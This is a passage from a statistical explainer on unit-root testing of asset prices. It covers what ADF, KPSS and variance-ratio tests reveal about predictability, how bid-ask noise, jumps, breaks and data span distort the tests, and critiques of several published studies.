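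R² = (1 − φ^h)/2

For φ = 0.99, the best possible forecast explains 0.5% of the variance of the next change, about 9% of the variance of the change over 20 steps, and about 46% over 250 steps. If shocks are normally distributed, the one-step forecast gets the direction right about 52% of the time. These figures assume that the forecaster knows φ and the mean exactly, and estimating them makes the forecast worse.

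R² never exceeds 50%, however long the horizon. Eventually the ending price is nearly independent of the starting price, so each contributes about half the variance of the price change, and the forecaster knows only the starting price.

The table compares three such series with a unit-root series whose returns follow r(t) = 0.3·r(t−1) + ε(t). Each entry is the share of the variance of the total change that the best forecast explains.

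| Steps ahead | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.998 | Unit root, return autocorrelation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 32.1% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 50.0% | 45.9% | 19.7% | 0.04% |

For a one-step forecast, the unit-root series is the most predictable of the four. The best forecast of its next return is 0.3 times the latest one, so R² is 0.3², or 9%, and the forecast gets the direction right about 60% of the time. An autocorrelation of 0.3 is roughly what Lo and MacKinlay measured in weekly returns on an equal-weighted index of US shares. The advantage disappears over longer horizons. After a return of 1%, the forecast is a further 0.3% next period, then 0.09% and so on. These add up to no more than about 0.43%, while the variance of the total change keeps growing with the horizon. At five steps, the series is about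 as predictable as the stationary one with φ = 0.99.

The formula also gives the size of the mean reversion that an ADF test can detect. Elliott and colleagues' power calculations imply that a test with a constant and T observations has an even chance of rejecting a unit root when 1 − φ is about 14/T. In a simple autoregression, one-step R² is then about 7/T. This is 1.2% for a weekly index with 569 observations, as in most of the African series, and 0.35% for the bond index with 1,992. Failing to reject is therefore some evidence that reversion to a fixed mean explains little of the next move, but it is not evidence about any other pattern in the returns.

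### Four combinations

The next price change can be predictable or unpredictable, whether or not the price has a unit root. The percentages here are one-step R².

| | Next change hard to predict | Next change easier to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Unit root | A pure random walk: 0% | Returns with autocorrelation 0.3: 9%. Shocks that reverse by 80% in the next period: 39% |
| No unit root | Slow mean reversion, φ = 0.99: 0.5% | Fast mean reversion, φ = 0.5: 25%. Independent noise around a trend: 50% |

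Ng and Perron tried the unit-root tests on a series whose changes follow a moving average with coefficient −0.8. The forecaster knows the last shock, which supplies 0.64 of the next change's total variance of 1.64, or 39%. A correct finding of a unit root in this series would lead many analysts to give up on forecasting the price, even though they could explain that much of the variance of its next move.

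Only a unit-root series can have changes that are completely unpredictable. A series with a constant mean and variance has to come back from its extremes, so its changes are always partly predictable, though in an AR(1) model with φ = 0.9999 the predictable part is only 0.005% of their variance. With enough data, a good unit-root test can tell an analyst whether a price has a unit root, but finding out whether a unit-root price has predictable changes takes other methods.

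Concluding that no model can help goes even further beyond the test result, because the ADF regression contains only the price's own past. A price that is a random walk by that standard may still follow another asset with a delay, as in the example from Hong and colleagues.

### The lagged changes in the regression

The ADF regression often includes an estimate of how returns depend on past returns, which is useful for short-horizon forecasting. Analysts add lagged changes to remove serial correlation from the errors, then usually ignore their coefficients. But with one lagged change, its coefficient δ₁ measures how much of one return carries over into the next. If γ is zero and δ₁ is 0.3, a 2% rise this week means an expected 0.6% rise next week, apart from the drift.

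In a sample of 1,216 weeks, the length Lo and MacKinlay used, a δ₁ of 0.3 would typically have a t-statistic of about 11 if volatility were constant. The same output could therefore show no evidence against a unit root and strong evidence that returns are predictable.

Osabuohien-Irabor chose the number of lagged changes with Ng and Perron's modified criterion, which selected at least one for 11 of the 14 log price indices, including 13 lags for Tunisia and 18 for Zambia. The tables list how many lags each regression used but not their coefficients, so a reader can't tell whether those markets had usable patterns. The criterion is also designed to favour longer lags. Even so, most of the regressions behind the conclusion that past prices are useless needed past returns to fit properly.

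Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples*, compared the Dickey-Fuller test with one that checks returns directly for correlation. They simulated two kinds of series that have a unit root but are not random walks. One had autocorrelated returns, and the other was the sum of a random walk and a stationary autoregression. The direct test detected the departure from a random walk more often in both cases. This is expected because both series satisfy the Dickey-Fuller test's null hypothesis of a unit root.

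### Running the ADF test on returns

Running the ADF test on returns instead of prices tests the null hypothesis that the returns themselves have a unit root. If they did, a 3% gain today would make 3% the best forecast for tomorrow, and daily returns would wander further from zero over time. The test nearly always rejects this hypothesis, and some analysts mistake the rejection for evidence that returns are predictable.

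In an autoregression for returns, r(t) = ρ·r(t−1) + ε(t), unpredictable returns have ρ = 0, and the test's null hypothesis is ρ = 1. A test that rules out 1 doesn't distinguish 0 from 0.3. In a long sample, the t-statistic from the regression with no lagged changes is roughly

−√T · √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

With T = 263 returns, the expected test statistic is about −16.2 for ρ = 0 and −11.9 for ρ = 0.3, both far below the critical value of −2.86. The test would fail to reject half the time only if ρ were about 0.94.

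In *Apakah Saham Farmasi di Bursa Efek Indonesia Mengikuti Hipotesis Random Walk*, Purnomo (2021) tested the daily log returns of six Indonesian pharmaceutical stocks from January 2020 to February 2021. All six ADF statistics were below −12, rejecting a unit root in each return series. Purnomo took this as evidence that the prices did not follow a random walk and that investors could hope to predict them and beat the market. Purnomo also fitted models that forecast each return from past returns and past shocks. The table lists the models' in-sample R² beside the ADF statistics.

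| Stock | ADF statistic on returns, with a constant | R² of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Indofarma | −12.00 | 9.4% |
| Kimia Farma | −12.01 | 10.4% |
| Pyridam Farma | −13.07 | 4.4% |
| Tempo Scan Pacific | −13.51 | 3.9% |
| Phapros | −13.55 | 3.2% |
| Kalbe Farma | −16.37 | 2.0% |

The test rejects a unit root most strongly for Kalbe Farma, the least predictable stock. Its statistic is almost exactly what 263 uncorrelated returns would give, while Indofarma's matches an autocorrelation of about 0.3. The evidence that some of these returns were predictable comes from the fitted models, and Purnomo concedes that with an R² of at most 10.4%, much of the movement may still be random.

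Purnomo then made the same substitution in a variance ratio test, using returns in place of log prices. The variance ratio divides the variance of a price's change over q periods by q times the variance of its one-period change, and it equals one for a random walk. If returns are uncorrelated, the difference between two of them has the same variance however many days apart they are, so the ratio is 1/q. For q = 2, 4, 8 and 16 that would be 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and Kalbe Farma's ratios were 0.53, 0.27, 0.11 and 0.06. Purnomo read them as a rejection of the random walk, although a price that follows a random walk would produce nearly the same numbers.

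*Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduces the Dickey-Fuller test to verify that prices follow a random walk with drift, but applies it to the returns of Goldman Sachs shares, getting a statistic of −52.4. Returns would also give a large negative statistic if the price followed a random walk, so the result is no evidence for or against one.

*Validating Weak-form Market Efficiency in United States Stock Markets* (2019) reports ADF rejections, with p-values well below 1%, for all 100 S&P 500 stocks in its ten-year sample. Rejecting for every stock is routine when the test is run on returns but would be extraordinary for log prices. The paper treats the rejections and its variance ratio tests as support for some degree of price predictability, but it also acknowledges that the tests "do nothing more than identify stationarity in general".

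A unit root in returns is unusual, so reports of one need explaining. *Unit-Root Tests and Excess Returns* contrasts several papers that found signs of one in foreign exchange and other markets with the conventional view that log prices have a unit root and log returns do not. It treats the idea that past returns cannot predict future ones as a separate, stronger view.

### Splitting a price into permanent and temporary parts

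In 1981 Stephen Beveridge and Charles Nelson showed how to construct the split of a unit-root series into a permanent and a temporary part. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, used their result to show how little a unit root by itself implies. Write each change as a drift plus a weighted sum of present and past shocks:

Δx(t) = μ + ε(t) + a₁·ε(t−1) + a₂·ε(t−2) + …

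The sum of the weights, a(1) = 1 + a₁ + a₂ + …, is the amount by which a shock of size one eventually raises the level. The split is then

x(t) = z(t) + c(t), with z(t) = μ + z(t−1) + a(1)·ε(t)

Here z is a random walk with drift and c is stationary. Apart from the drift, z(t) is the long-run forecast of the price, and c(t) is the gap between today's price and that forecast. Any predictable movement beyond the drift comes from the expected closing of this gap.

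With a return autocorrelation of 0.3, the weights are 1, 0.3, 0.09 and so on, so a(1) is about 1.43. A 1% surprise then raises z by 1.43% but the price by only 1%, so c is −0.43% and the forecaster expects the price to rise by another 0.43%. If 80% of each shock reverses, a(1) is 0.2. A 1% surprise then raises z by only 0.2%, so c is 0.8% and the forecaster expects the price to fall by 0.8% in the next period. In a pure random walk, a(1) is one and c is always zero.

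"Has a unit root" therefore means "contains a random walk", and that random walk can be arbitrarily small. For example, a stationary log price with φ = 0.5 and daily shocks of 1% typically lies about 1.15% from its mean. Adding an independent random walk with daily shocks of 0.01% gives the price a unit root, but the random walk needs more than 13,000 trading days, or over 50 years, before it typically strays that far. Until then the price behaves almost exactly like the stationary one, and about 25% of the variance of its next daily change is predictable.

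Cochrane also showed that the disguise works in the other direction. The size of the random walk depends on the autocorrelations of the changes, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on:

a(1)²·σ² = (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …)·Var(Δx)

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. There is a unit root if the infinite sum in brackets is above zero, and none if it is exactly zero. For any finite number of autocorrelations, it is possible to construct a series without a unit root that matches all of them and makes up the difference later.

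If weekly returns have an autocorrelation of 0.3 that fades as in the earlier example, the sum is 1.86. Lowering each of the next 500 autocorrelations by about 0.002 would bring the sum to zero and remove the unit root. With 1,216 weeks of data, each estimated autocorrelation has a sampling error of about 0.03, so nobody could detect reductions this small. The forecast for next week would hardly change.

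Cochrane concluded that a(1) concerns only the extremely long run, and that no finite sample can settle whether it is zero without an added assumption about distant lags. Every unit-root test relies on such an assumption; Dickey and Fuller, for example, assumed a known, finite number of lags. The assumption makes it possible to distinguish a pure random walk from a particular stationary series by ruling out the cases in between.

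Cochrane described these results as a warning, "not a criticism of the unit root tests per se". The warning is against applying the tests without regard to their low power and the restrictions they impose, especially when an analyst uses the result to choose the next model or statistical theory. Cochrane gave an example where the exact answer matters for economics. If dividend growth and discount rates are stationary, the ratio of price to dividends has a unit root if and only if there is a bubble. Cochrane added that other examples are hard to find.

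Share prices and exchange rates may be borderline cases. Cochrane cited estimates from the late 1980s in which their changes have large positive autocorrelations at the first few lags, followed by many small negative ones that may add up to a small a(1). A plausible estimate of a(1) would require looking at least five or ten years ahead. Someone forecasting next week's return needs only the first few autocorrelations, and can estimate them directly from returns.

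## Why the tests miss mean reversion and reject falsely

Forecasters who plan to trade on a price's distance from its mean need to know whether the price returns to that mean. The ADF test often misses mean reversion when it exists. It can also reject a true unit root, because market prices contain trading noise, jumps and shifts in level that its critical values do not allow for.

### The length of the record

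The power of the ADF test depends mainly on c = T(φ − 1), where T is the number of observations. In large samples, the test has the same power on a shorter series that reverts quickly as on a longer one that reverts slowly, if both have the same c. Elliott and colleagues calculated the power of 5% tests at several values of c. The table applies their figures to a log price with a daily φ of 0.99, which has a half-life of 69 trading days.

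| Daily data | c | ADF, constant | ADF, constant and trend | DF-GLS, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (250 days) | −2.5 | under 12% | under 9% | under 32% |
| 2 years | −5 | 12% | 9% | 32% |
| 4 years | −10 | 31% | 19% | 75% |
| 8 years | −20 | 85% | 61% | nearly 100% |

With one year of prices, the ADF test rejects only slightly more often than it would for a true random walk. With four years, it still has less than one chance in three of rejecting. These are large-sample figures, and power is lower in practice because the coefficients on lagged changes also have to be estimated. In Elliott and colleagues' simulations with 100 observations and c = −20, the ADF test with a constant rejected 59% of the time, compared with the large-sample figure of 85%. The figures in the DF-GLS column apply to a series that starts near its mean. When Elliott and colleagues drew the starting point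 at random from the series' normal range, the power of DF-GLS at c = −10 fell from 60% to 37% in samples of 100, while the power of the ADF test stayed at about 23%.

Using minute prices instead of daily prices for the same year barely changes c, because φ changes with the sampling interval. The number of observations rises from 250 to 97,500, but a price that keeps 99% of its gap from one day to the next keeps about 99.9974% of it from one minute to the next. So c is 97,500 × (−0.0000258), or −2.51, compared with −2.50 for daily prices. A second year of daily prices would move c to −5.

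In the regression, too, sampling the same path n times as often leaves the t-statistic unchanged. The pull per period, γ, becomes n times smaller. The variance of each shock also becomes n times smaller, while the sum of squared levels becomes n times larger. The standard error of γ̂ is the square root of the ratio of the shock variance to that sum, so it shrinks by the same factor as γ. Evidence of mean reversion comes from seeing a price leave its mean and come back. With a half-life of 69 days, a price makes only a few such trips in a year, and sampling every minute does not add any.

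Perron and Shiller (1984), in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, calculated the power of several tests over a fixed time span sampled at different frequencies. For a Dickey-Fuller-type t-test, power depended more on the span than on the number of observations over a substantial range of cases. For a runs test, which counts how often returns change sign, power fell rapidly once the number of observations passed a certain point. The runs test looks for correlation between neighbouring returns, which is −(1 − φ)/2 in a mean-reverting AR(1) series with coefficient φ. As sampling becomes more frequent, this correlation shrinks in proportion to the sampling interval, while its sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the interval.

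The value of c is about −0.69 times the span of the data divided by the half-life. The ADF test with a constant therefore needs about 20 half-lives of data for an even chance of rejecting, and DF-GLS needs about 10. For the ADF test, that is under two years of data if a price has a half-life of one month, but 20 years if the half-life is one year. *Size Distortions of Tests of the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity* (Caner and Kilian, 2000) cites a consensus that real exchange rates, which are adjusted for the two countries' price levels, have half-lives of three to five years. An ADF test would need 60 to 100 years of data for an even chance of detecting this mean reversion, and major currencies have floated only since 1973.

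Fine sampling does help when reversion is fast. If part of a price reverts within minutes, a few days of minute data contain hundreds of reversions. In traded prices, however, the fastest reversion usually comes from the way the market records trades.

### Bid-ask noise

Buyers who trade at once usually pay the ask price, and sellers receive the slightly lower bid price. The recorded price therefore bounces between the two even when the asset's value has not changed. Let v(t) be the log of the underlying value, which follows a random walk whose shocks e(t) have variance σ² per interval. Let s be half the gap between bid and ask, and let q(t) be +1 if the last trade was at the ask and −1 if it was at the bid. The recorded log price is v(t) + s·q(t), and the return is

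r(t) = e(t) + s·[q(t) − q(t−1)]

If each trade is equally likely to be at the bid or the ask, independently of the others, the return has variance σ² + 2s². The term s·q(t) raises today's return and lowers the next one, so neighbouring returns have covariance −s². Their correlation is

−s² / (σ² + 2s²)

and returns further apart are uncorrelated. Over a long interval σ² is much larger than s², and the correlation is close to zero. As the interval shrinks, σ² shrinks with it but s² stays the same, so the correlation approaches −0.5.

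The table is for a share with 1% daily volatility, a 6.5-hour trading day and a 0.1% bid-ask spread. Returns correlated only with their immediate neighbours have the pattern of a first-order moving average, so the last column gives the matching moving-average coefficient.

| Sampling interval | Standard deviation of true move | Correlation of neighbouring returns | Moving-average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
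| 1 day | 1% | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| 10 minutes | 0.16% | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 1 minute | 0.05% | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| 10 seconds | 0.02% | −0.46 | −0.66 |
| 1 second | 0.007% | −0.50 | −0.88 |

The recorded price still has a unit root because it contains v(t), but the bounce makes it look mean-reverting, since a price at the ask is more likely to fall next than to rise. For a series that starts at zero, the numerator of γ̂ equals the squared endpoint minus the sum of squared changes, all divided by two. This numerator averages zero for a pure random walk. The bounce adds about 2s² to each squared change and almost nothing to the squared endpoint, so it lowers the numerator by about T·s².

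Davidson's *Size Distortion of Bootstrap Tests* (2010) describes this as the moving average nearly cancelling the unit root. At a coefficient of exactly −1, they cancel completely and the series has no unit root. Ng and Perron cite simulations by Schwert (1989) in which Phillips-Perron tests rejected a true unit root up to 100% of the time when the coefficient was close to −1. The ADF test also rejects far too often. In samples of 100 with a coefficient of −0.8, Elliott and colleagues found that it wrongly rejected 46% of the time at a nominal 5% level, even though a data-based rule chose the number of lags.

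More observations do not solve the problem. With a coefficient of −0.8 and two lagged changes, Ng and Perron's DF-GLS test with a constant wrongly rejected in 62% of samples of 100 and 61% of samples of 250. They proved that, as the coefficient approaches −1, the number of lags must grow at least as fast as the square root of the sample size, or the test eventually always rejects. The number chosen by their modified AIC grows that fast, but the number chosen by the BIC does not. With 250 observations and a trend, the false rejection rate was 69% at the three lags the BIC usually picked. At the modified AIC's eight lags it was 15%, which is still three times the intended rate. With a milder coefficient of −0.5 and a constant, four lags were enough to cut the rate from 54% to 7%.

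Davidson tried a bootstrap instead. The analyst estimates the moving-average coefficient, simulates many unit-root series with that coefficient, and compares the ADF statistic with the simulated statistics rather than the standard critical values. When the coefficient was estimated well, very little distortion remained, even when its true value was close to −1. The experiments assumed that the changes follow a first-order moving average, as the simple bid-ask model also implies.

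An analyst can more easily avoid the noise by using the midpoint between the bid and the ask, or by sampling less often. In the example, ten-minute prices have a correlation of only −0.08. Power depends on the span, so dropping the one-second prices loses almost none of it. A rejection caused by the bounce is also no use to a trader, who would have to buy at the ask and sell at the bid to act on it.

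### Changing volatility

Market volatility comes in clusters, with calm months and turbulent ones. The usual model is GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), in which the variance of today's shock is

h(t) = ω + α·ε(t−1)² + β·h(t−1)

A large shock raises the next period's variance, and the effect is then multiplied by α + β each period. Half of it is gone after about seven periods when α + β is 0.90, and after about 69 when α + β is 0.99.

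The evidence on how much volatility clustering affects unit-root tests is mixed. Elliott and colleagues simulated shocks with α + β = 0.90, and the ADF test wrongly rejected 6% of the time, the same as with constant variance. But *A GARCH Model for Testing Market Efficiency* (Narayan and Liu, 2015) cites a 1993 study by Kim and Schmidt in which Dickey-Fuller tests rejected too often when volatility clustered, and more so as α + β approached one.

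Laurent and Shi (2022), in *Unit Root Test with High-Frequency Data*, ran a more realistic simulation of ten-minute prices, with clustered volatility that had a half-life of about 20 days, the usual pattern of busy and quiet hours within the day, and a small amount of trading noise. Without jumps, the Dickey-Fuller test wrongly rejected in favour of mean reversion in 7.3% of samples covering 60 trading days and 6.0% of samples covering 200. These errors are small, but Laurent and Shi warn that changing volatility matters more in windows shorter than about five days.

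Their result on noise depends on the ten-minute interval. The noise variance was 0.05% of the daily return variance, which implies a correlation of only −0.02 between neighbouring ten-minute returns. The same noise would produce a correlation of −0.48 between neighbouring one-second returns.

### Jumps

Prices sometimes jump, for example after a company announcement. Laurent and Shi added one jump of 1.8%, twice the daily volatility, to their simulated random walks each week. The jumps in each experiment were either all upward or all downward. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected the true random walk.

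| Trading days covered | Jumps | Rejects in favour of mean reversion | Rejects in favour of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Upward | 1.5% | 20.6% |
| 60 | Downward | 1.5% | 22.9% |
| 200 | Upward | 0.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | Downward | 1.0% | 39.7% |

The test for mean reversion almost never rejects the random walk, so it has less power to detect reversion when prices do revert. The right-tailed test for bubbles falsely detects a bubble in up to two out of five random walks.

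Much of this probably comes from the jumps all having the same sign. Twelve upward jumps of 1.8% in 60 days add up to almost 22%, about three times the distance a random walk with this volatility typically covers in that time. The price therefore behaves like a random walk with a strong drift. The Dickey-Fuller statistic with a constant then roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls below −2.86 only about 0.2% of the time and above −0.08 about 53% of the time. The simulated rates lie between these figures and the intended 5%. Jumps in both directions would largely cancel out and should distort the test much less.

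Laurent and Shi look for returns that are too large for the recent level of volatility, and add a separate dummy variable for each one to the regression so that the jump no longer affects the estimate of γ. They simulate new critical values for each sample, because the test statistic's distribution depends on the dates and sizes of the jumps. In the same experiments, the corrected test had false rejection rates between 3.8% and 5.9%.

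Their results on power are harder to apply to ordinary prices. In the simulations, the log price starts at 6.959, the log of the Nasdaq composite index in January 1996, and reverts towards a mean of almost zero. With the fastest reversion they tried, the price would fall by about 88% in 60 days. The experiment shows that the test can detect such a collapse, but gives little evidence on whether it can detect reversion to a nearby mean.

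They also applied both tests to ten-minute prices of the Nasdaq index. For the turbulent weeks from August to mid-October 2015, the ordinary statistic was −2.41 against a critical value of −2.86, so the test did not reject. After allowing for 22 jumps, the statistic was −3.03 against a critical value of −2.71, so the test rejected in favour of mean reversion. For January to early March 2000, just before the dot-com peak, the ordinary test found explosive growth and the jump-corrected test did not. The conclusion for either period therefore depends on how the test handles a few dozen ten-minute returns.

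### Breaks in the level

A structural break, meaning a lasting change in a series' mean or trend, can completely hide mean reversion. Suppose a log price has φ = 0.5 and daily shocks of 1%, so that it closes half of any gap from its mean in a day. In a year of data, the ADF statistic without lagged changes would typically be about −9, a strong rejection of a unit root. If the level to which the price returns rises by 10% halfway through the year, the price spends the first six months below its full-year average and the last six above it. The typical statistic is then about −2.0, which is too weak to reject a unit root, and the estimated half-life is about 21 days instead of one. A forecaster who knew about the break could still explain about a quarter of the variance of the next day's return.

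Breaks can also produce false rejections, depending on when they happen. Suppose an artificial price stays at one level, drops once by a large amount, and stays at the new level for the rest of a 250-day sample, with no mean reversion. If the drop comes on the tenth day, the Dickey-Fuller statistic with a constant is −5.1, because the average lies close to the lower level and the drop looks like a return to it in the regression. A drop on day 25 gives −3.05, which is still a rejection, and a drop in the middle of the sample gives −1.0. Ordinary daily movements would dilute the effect, so a real price would need a very large drop to cause a false rejection. But the example is a reason to be careful with samples that begin shortly before a crash.

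Tests that allow for breaks add a dummy variable that switches on at the break date. In early versions, such as Perron's 1989 test, the analyst supplies the date. Later versions choose it by searching all possible dates. Rejection then requires a more negative test statistic, because shifts in the mean placed wherever they fit best can make many random walks look mean-reverting. In Narayan and Liu's simulations with two breaks, the 5% critical value was around −3.7, compared with −2.87 for an ordinary test.

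Laurent and Shi note that the analyst must also choose what kind of break to allow, for example whether it affects the level or the slope, and that different choices often give different results. They prefer short spans of high-frequency data because there is less time for a break to occur. But a short span gives the tests little power against slow reversion.

### A study of 156 US stocks

Narayan and Liu combined the two corrections in a regression that allows two breaks in the mean at unknown dates and estimates a GARCH model of the variance at the same time. In simulations with 250 observations and large breaks, their test detected mean reversion 98% of the time, compared with 24% for a version that ignored the breaks.

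They then tested the monthly prices of 156 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from January 1980 to December 2007. The test rejected a unit root for 63 of them, or 40%. The share ranged from 3 of 19 utilities to 18 of 31 industrial companies. The text gives the significance levels as 5% and 10%, but a note to the results gives 1% and 5%. The note's levels fit the results better, since the cut-off between the 63 and the rest is close to the 5% critical values that Narayan and Liu simulated.

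A rejection rate of 40% is far above 5%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Still, there are reasons to doubt that 40% of share prices revert to a mean. As a robustness check, Narayan and Liu repeated the test on nearly 800 stocks from 2000 to 2007 and found mean reversion in 45%. They treat the similar percentages as reassuring, but power depends on the span of the data, and eight years contain less than a third as many half-lives as 28 years. If the rejections came from slow mean reversion, the shorter sample should have produced far fewer. The larger group may contain different kinds of companies, but the result would also fit a test that rejects too easily in small samples. In their simulations with mild breaks, the test rejected somewhat too often (6.8%) with 150 observations, and the shorter sample has only 96 months.

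Some individual results also look wrong. The statistic for Marathon Oil is −31.6, with two breaks only two months apart. A series of independent monthly values would give only about −18 in a sample of this length. A share price can't revert faster than such a series, so the estimation probably failed.

Narayan and Liu also checked whether the test result could help an investor. They divided the stocks into those for which the test had rejected a unit root and those for which it had not, and each month used the regression's forecasts to choose the stock with the highest expected return in each group. The first group gave the higher return in five of the nine sectors, hardly better than chance, but did better in eight of the nine on a measure that also penalises risk. However, they sorted the stocks using tests on the whole period to 2007, while the trading simulation began in 1994, when an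 investor could not have known which group a stock would end up in.

### Testing many series or many windows

Anyone who runs 5% tests on many prices should expect some false rejections. If all 156 stocks had unit roots and the test falsely rejected exactly 5% of the time, it would reject for about eight of them. In the African study by Osabuohien-Irabor, the ADF test rejected a unit root for one of 14 share indices, Botswana's. If all 14 had unit roots and the tests were independent 5% tests, the chance of at least one rejection would be 51%.

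Low power raises the share of rejections that are false. Suppose an analyst screens 1,000 shares with four years of daily prices, and that 100 of them revert to a mean with φ = 0.99 while the other 900 have unit roots. The ADF test with a constant rejects for about 31 of the 100 and about 45 of the 900, so nearly 60% of the rejections are false. With only one year of prices, it would reject for fewer than 12 of the 100 and still for about 45 of the 900, so at least about four in five rejections would be false.

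The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 156 tests, each p-value must be below about 0.03% to keep the chance of any false rejection under 5%. Few slowly reverting prices could meet such a strict threshold. A looser approach accepts some false rejections but estimates their number. In Narayan and Liu's study, 38 stocks rejected at the 1% level, where chance would produce one or two. Because share prices tend to move together, the number of false rejections can vary much more between studies than it would for independent series, though the average stays the same.

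Rolling windows are another way of running many tests. A trader might run the ADF test every day on the last 250 prices and start trading when it rejects. For a random walk, the chance of at least one rejection in ten separate one-year windows is 40%, and a window that moves forward daily has many more chances to reject. Because neighbouring windows share almost all their data, false rejections come in runs that can last for weeks and look as if the price has started to revert. Ordinary ADF critical values don't allow for the many windows, but those of Phillips, Shi and Yu's bubble test do.

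Laurent and Shi's Nasdaq results are a small example. They tested six periods in each direction at the 5% level. If the price had been a random walk throughout, the chance of at least one rejection would have been about 47%. They also chose the periods based on well-known market events, which makes unusual behaviour more likely in at least one of them.

### Adding a stationarity test

An analyst might add the KPSS test because the ADF test has low power. Caner and Kilian showed that even when the ADF test doesn't reject a unit root and the KPSS test rejects stationarity, the series may still be stationary. They simulated 20,000 stationary first-order autoregressions for each case and counted how often a 5% KPSS test with a constant wrongly rejected stationarity.

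| φ | Half-life in periods | 100 observations | 300 observations | 600 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| 0.98 | 34 | 45% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 51% | 69% | 76% |

For φ = 0.99, the false rejection rate rises with the sample size over this range because of how the denominator of the KPSS statistic estimates the long-run variance. With 600 observations, Caner and Kilian used 18 covariances in the estimate, a number they chose because earlier studies had found that it worked well. But a series with φ = 0.99 stays correlated with its own past for hundreds of periods, and its true long-run variance is 199 times its ordinary variance. The estimate from the first 18 covariances is only about 18 times the ordinary variance, so the denominator is far too small and the statistic far too large.

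The KPSS test thus makes mistakes on the same series as the ADF test, and both mistakes favour a unit root. With φ = 0.99 and 600 observations, c is −6, so the ADF test rejects the unit root less than 31% of the time. The KPSS test rejects stationarity 76% of the time. In at least 45% of samples, then, both tests wrongly indicate a unit root. Caner and Kilian conclude that running both tests tends to favour a unit root "regardless of whether it is true". Their conclusion is less hopeful than Amano and van Norden's, but it is probably safer to rely on for prices, which revert slowly if they revert at all.

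They also tested monthly real exchange rates against the dollar for 17 countries from 1973 to 1997. At the 10% level, the KPSS test rejected stationarity for seven countries, and the DF-GLS test rejected a unit root for three. Both tests rejected for Greece and Italy, so their exchange rates apparently neither had a unit root nor were stationary. At the 5% level, DF-GLS rejected for none of the 17. With quarterly data over almost the same years, it rejected for 11 of 20 countries. Changing the frequency should have had little effect on the test's power, so the choice of lags and critical values may explain much of the difference.

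Simulating a stationary series with a plausible half-life gives corrected critical values for the KPSS test. For monthly data, the 5% critical value rises from 0.463 to 1.438 with a half-life of three years, and to 1.590 with a half-life of five years. The corrected test rarely rejects stationarity, even when it should. When Caner and Kilian simulated series with a unit root, it rejected stationarity in only 20% to 32% of them. Among the real exchange rates, it still rejected stationarity only for Japan's, so for the other countries the tests could not distinguish a unit root from a half-life of a few years.

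## Tests that look for patterns in returns

Testing whether past returns help predict the next one usually takes much less data than testing whether a price has a unit root. If neighbouring returns have a correlation of 0.1, the last return explains 1% of the variance of the next, and a test has an even chance of detecting this with about 400 returns. The test's power depends more on the number of returns than on the number of years they cover, so a forecaster can collect 400 hourly share returns in about three months.

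### Autocorrelations and the Box-Pierce test

The autocorrelation ρ(k) is the correlation between returns k periods apart. An analyst estimates it from T returns with average r̄:

ρ̂(k) = Σ (r(t) − r̄)·(r(t−k) − r̄) / Σ (r(t) − r̄)²

If returns are independent and have constant variance, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 1/√T. For 1,216 weekly returns the standard error is 0.029, so an estimate beyond ±0.056 is significant at the 5% level. Statistical programs usually draw these limits as a band on a chart of the autocorrelations. On a chart with 20 lags, about one estimate falls outside the band by chance.

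George Box and David Pierce proposed testing the first m autocorrelations together by adding up their squares:

Q = T·Σ ρ̂(k)²

If all the true autocorrelations are zero, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Greta Ljung and Box later replaced T·ρ̂(k)² with T(T+2)·ρ̂(k)²/(T−k), because the estimate at lag k uses only T − k products and is slightly too small. This increases the lag-10 term by 30% with 50 returns and by 1% with 1,216 returns.

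The choice of m strongly affects how often the test detects autocorrelation. Suppose that only the first autocorrelation is nonzero, at 0.1, and the analyst has 500 returns. A test on that lag alone detects it about 61% of the time, while a Box-Pierce test on 20 lags detects it about 19% of the time because the other 19 lags add only noise.

### The variance ratio

Squaring the autocorrelations discards their signs, so a large Q does not tell a forecaster whether returns tend to continue or reverse. The variance ratio keeps the signs. A return over q periods is the sum of q one-period returns, so its variance is the sum of their variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Among q consecutive returns, q − k pairs lie k periods apart. If γ(k) is the covariance at lag k, the variance of the q-period return is

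q·γ(0) + 2·Σ (q − k)·γ(k), summing over k = 1 to q − 1

Dividing by q·γ(0) gives

VR(q) = 1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/q)·ρ(k)

For q = 2 the variance ratio is 1 + ρ(1). Suppose weekly returns have a standard deviation of 2%, and so a variance of 4, with an autocorrelation of 0.3. The two-week return would have a variance of 8 if the weeks were uncorrelated. The covariance adds 2 × 0.3 × 4 = 2.4, so the variance is 10.4 and the ratio is 10.4/8 = 1.30. If the autocorrelations at longer lags fall to 0.09, 0.027 and so on, VR(4) is 1.55 and the ratio approaches 1.86 at long horizons. This limit is the same sum of autocorrelations that Cochrane used to measure the size of the random walk in a price.

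Returns tend to continue when the ratio is above one and to reverse when it is below one. Hong and colleagues show that temporary mispricing pushes the ratio below one at long horizons, while a bubble that lasts for a fixed share of the sample pushes it towards its maximum, q.

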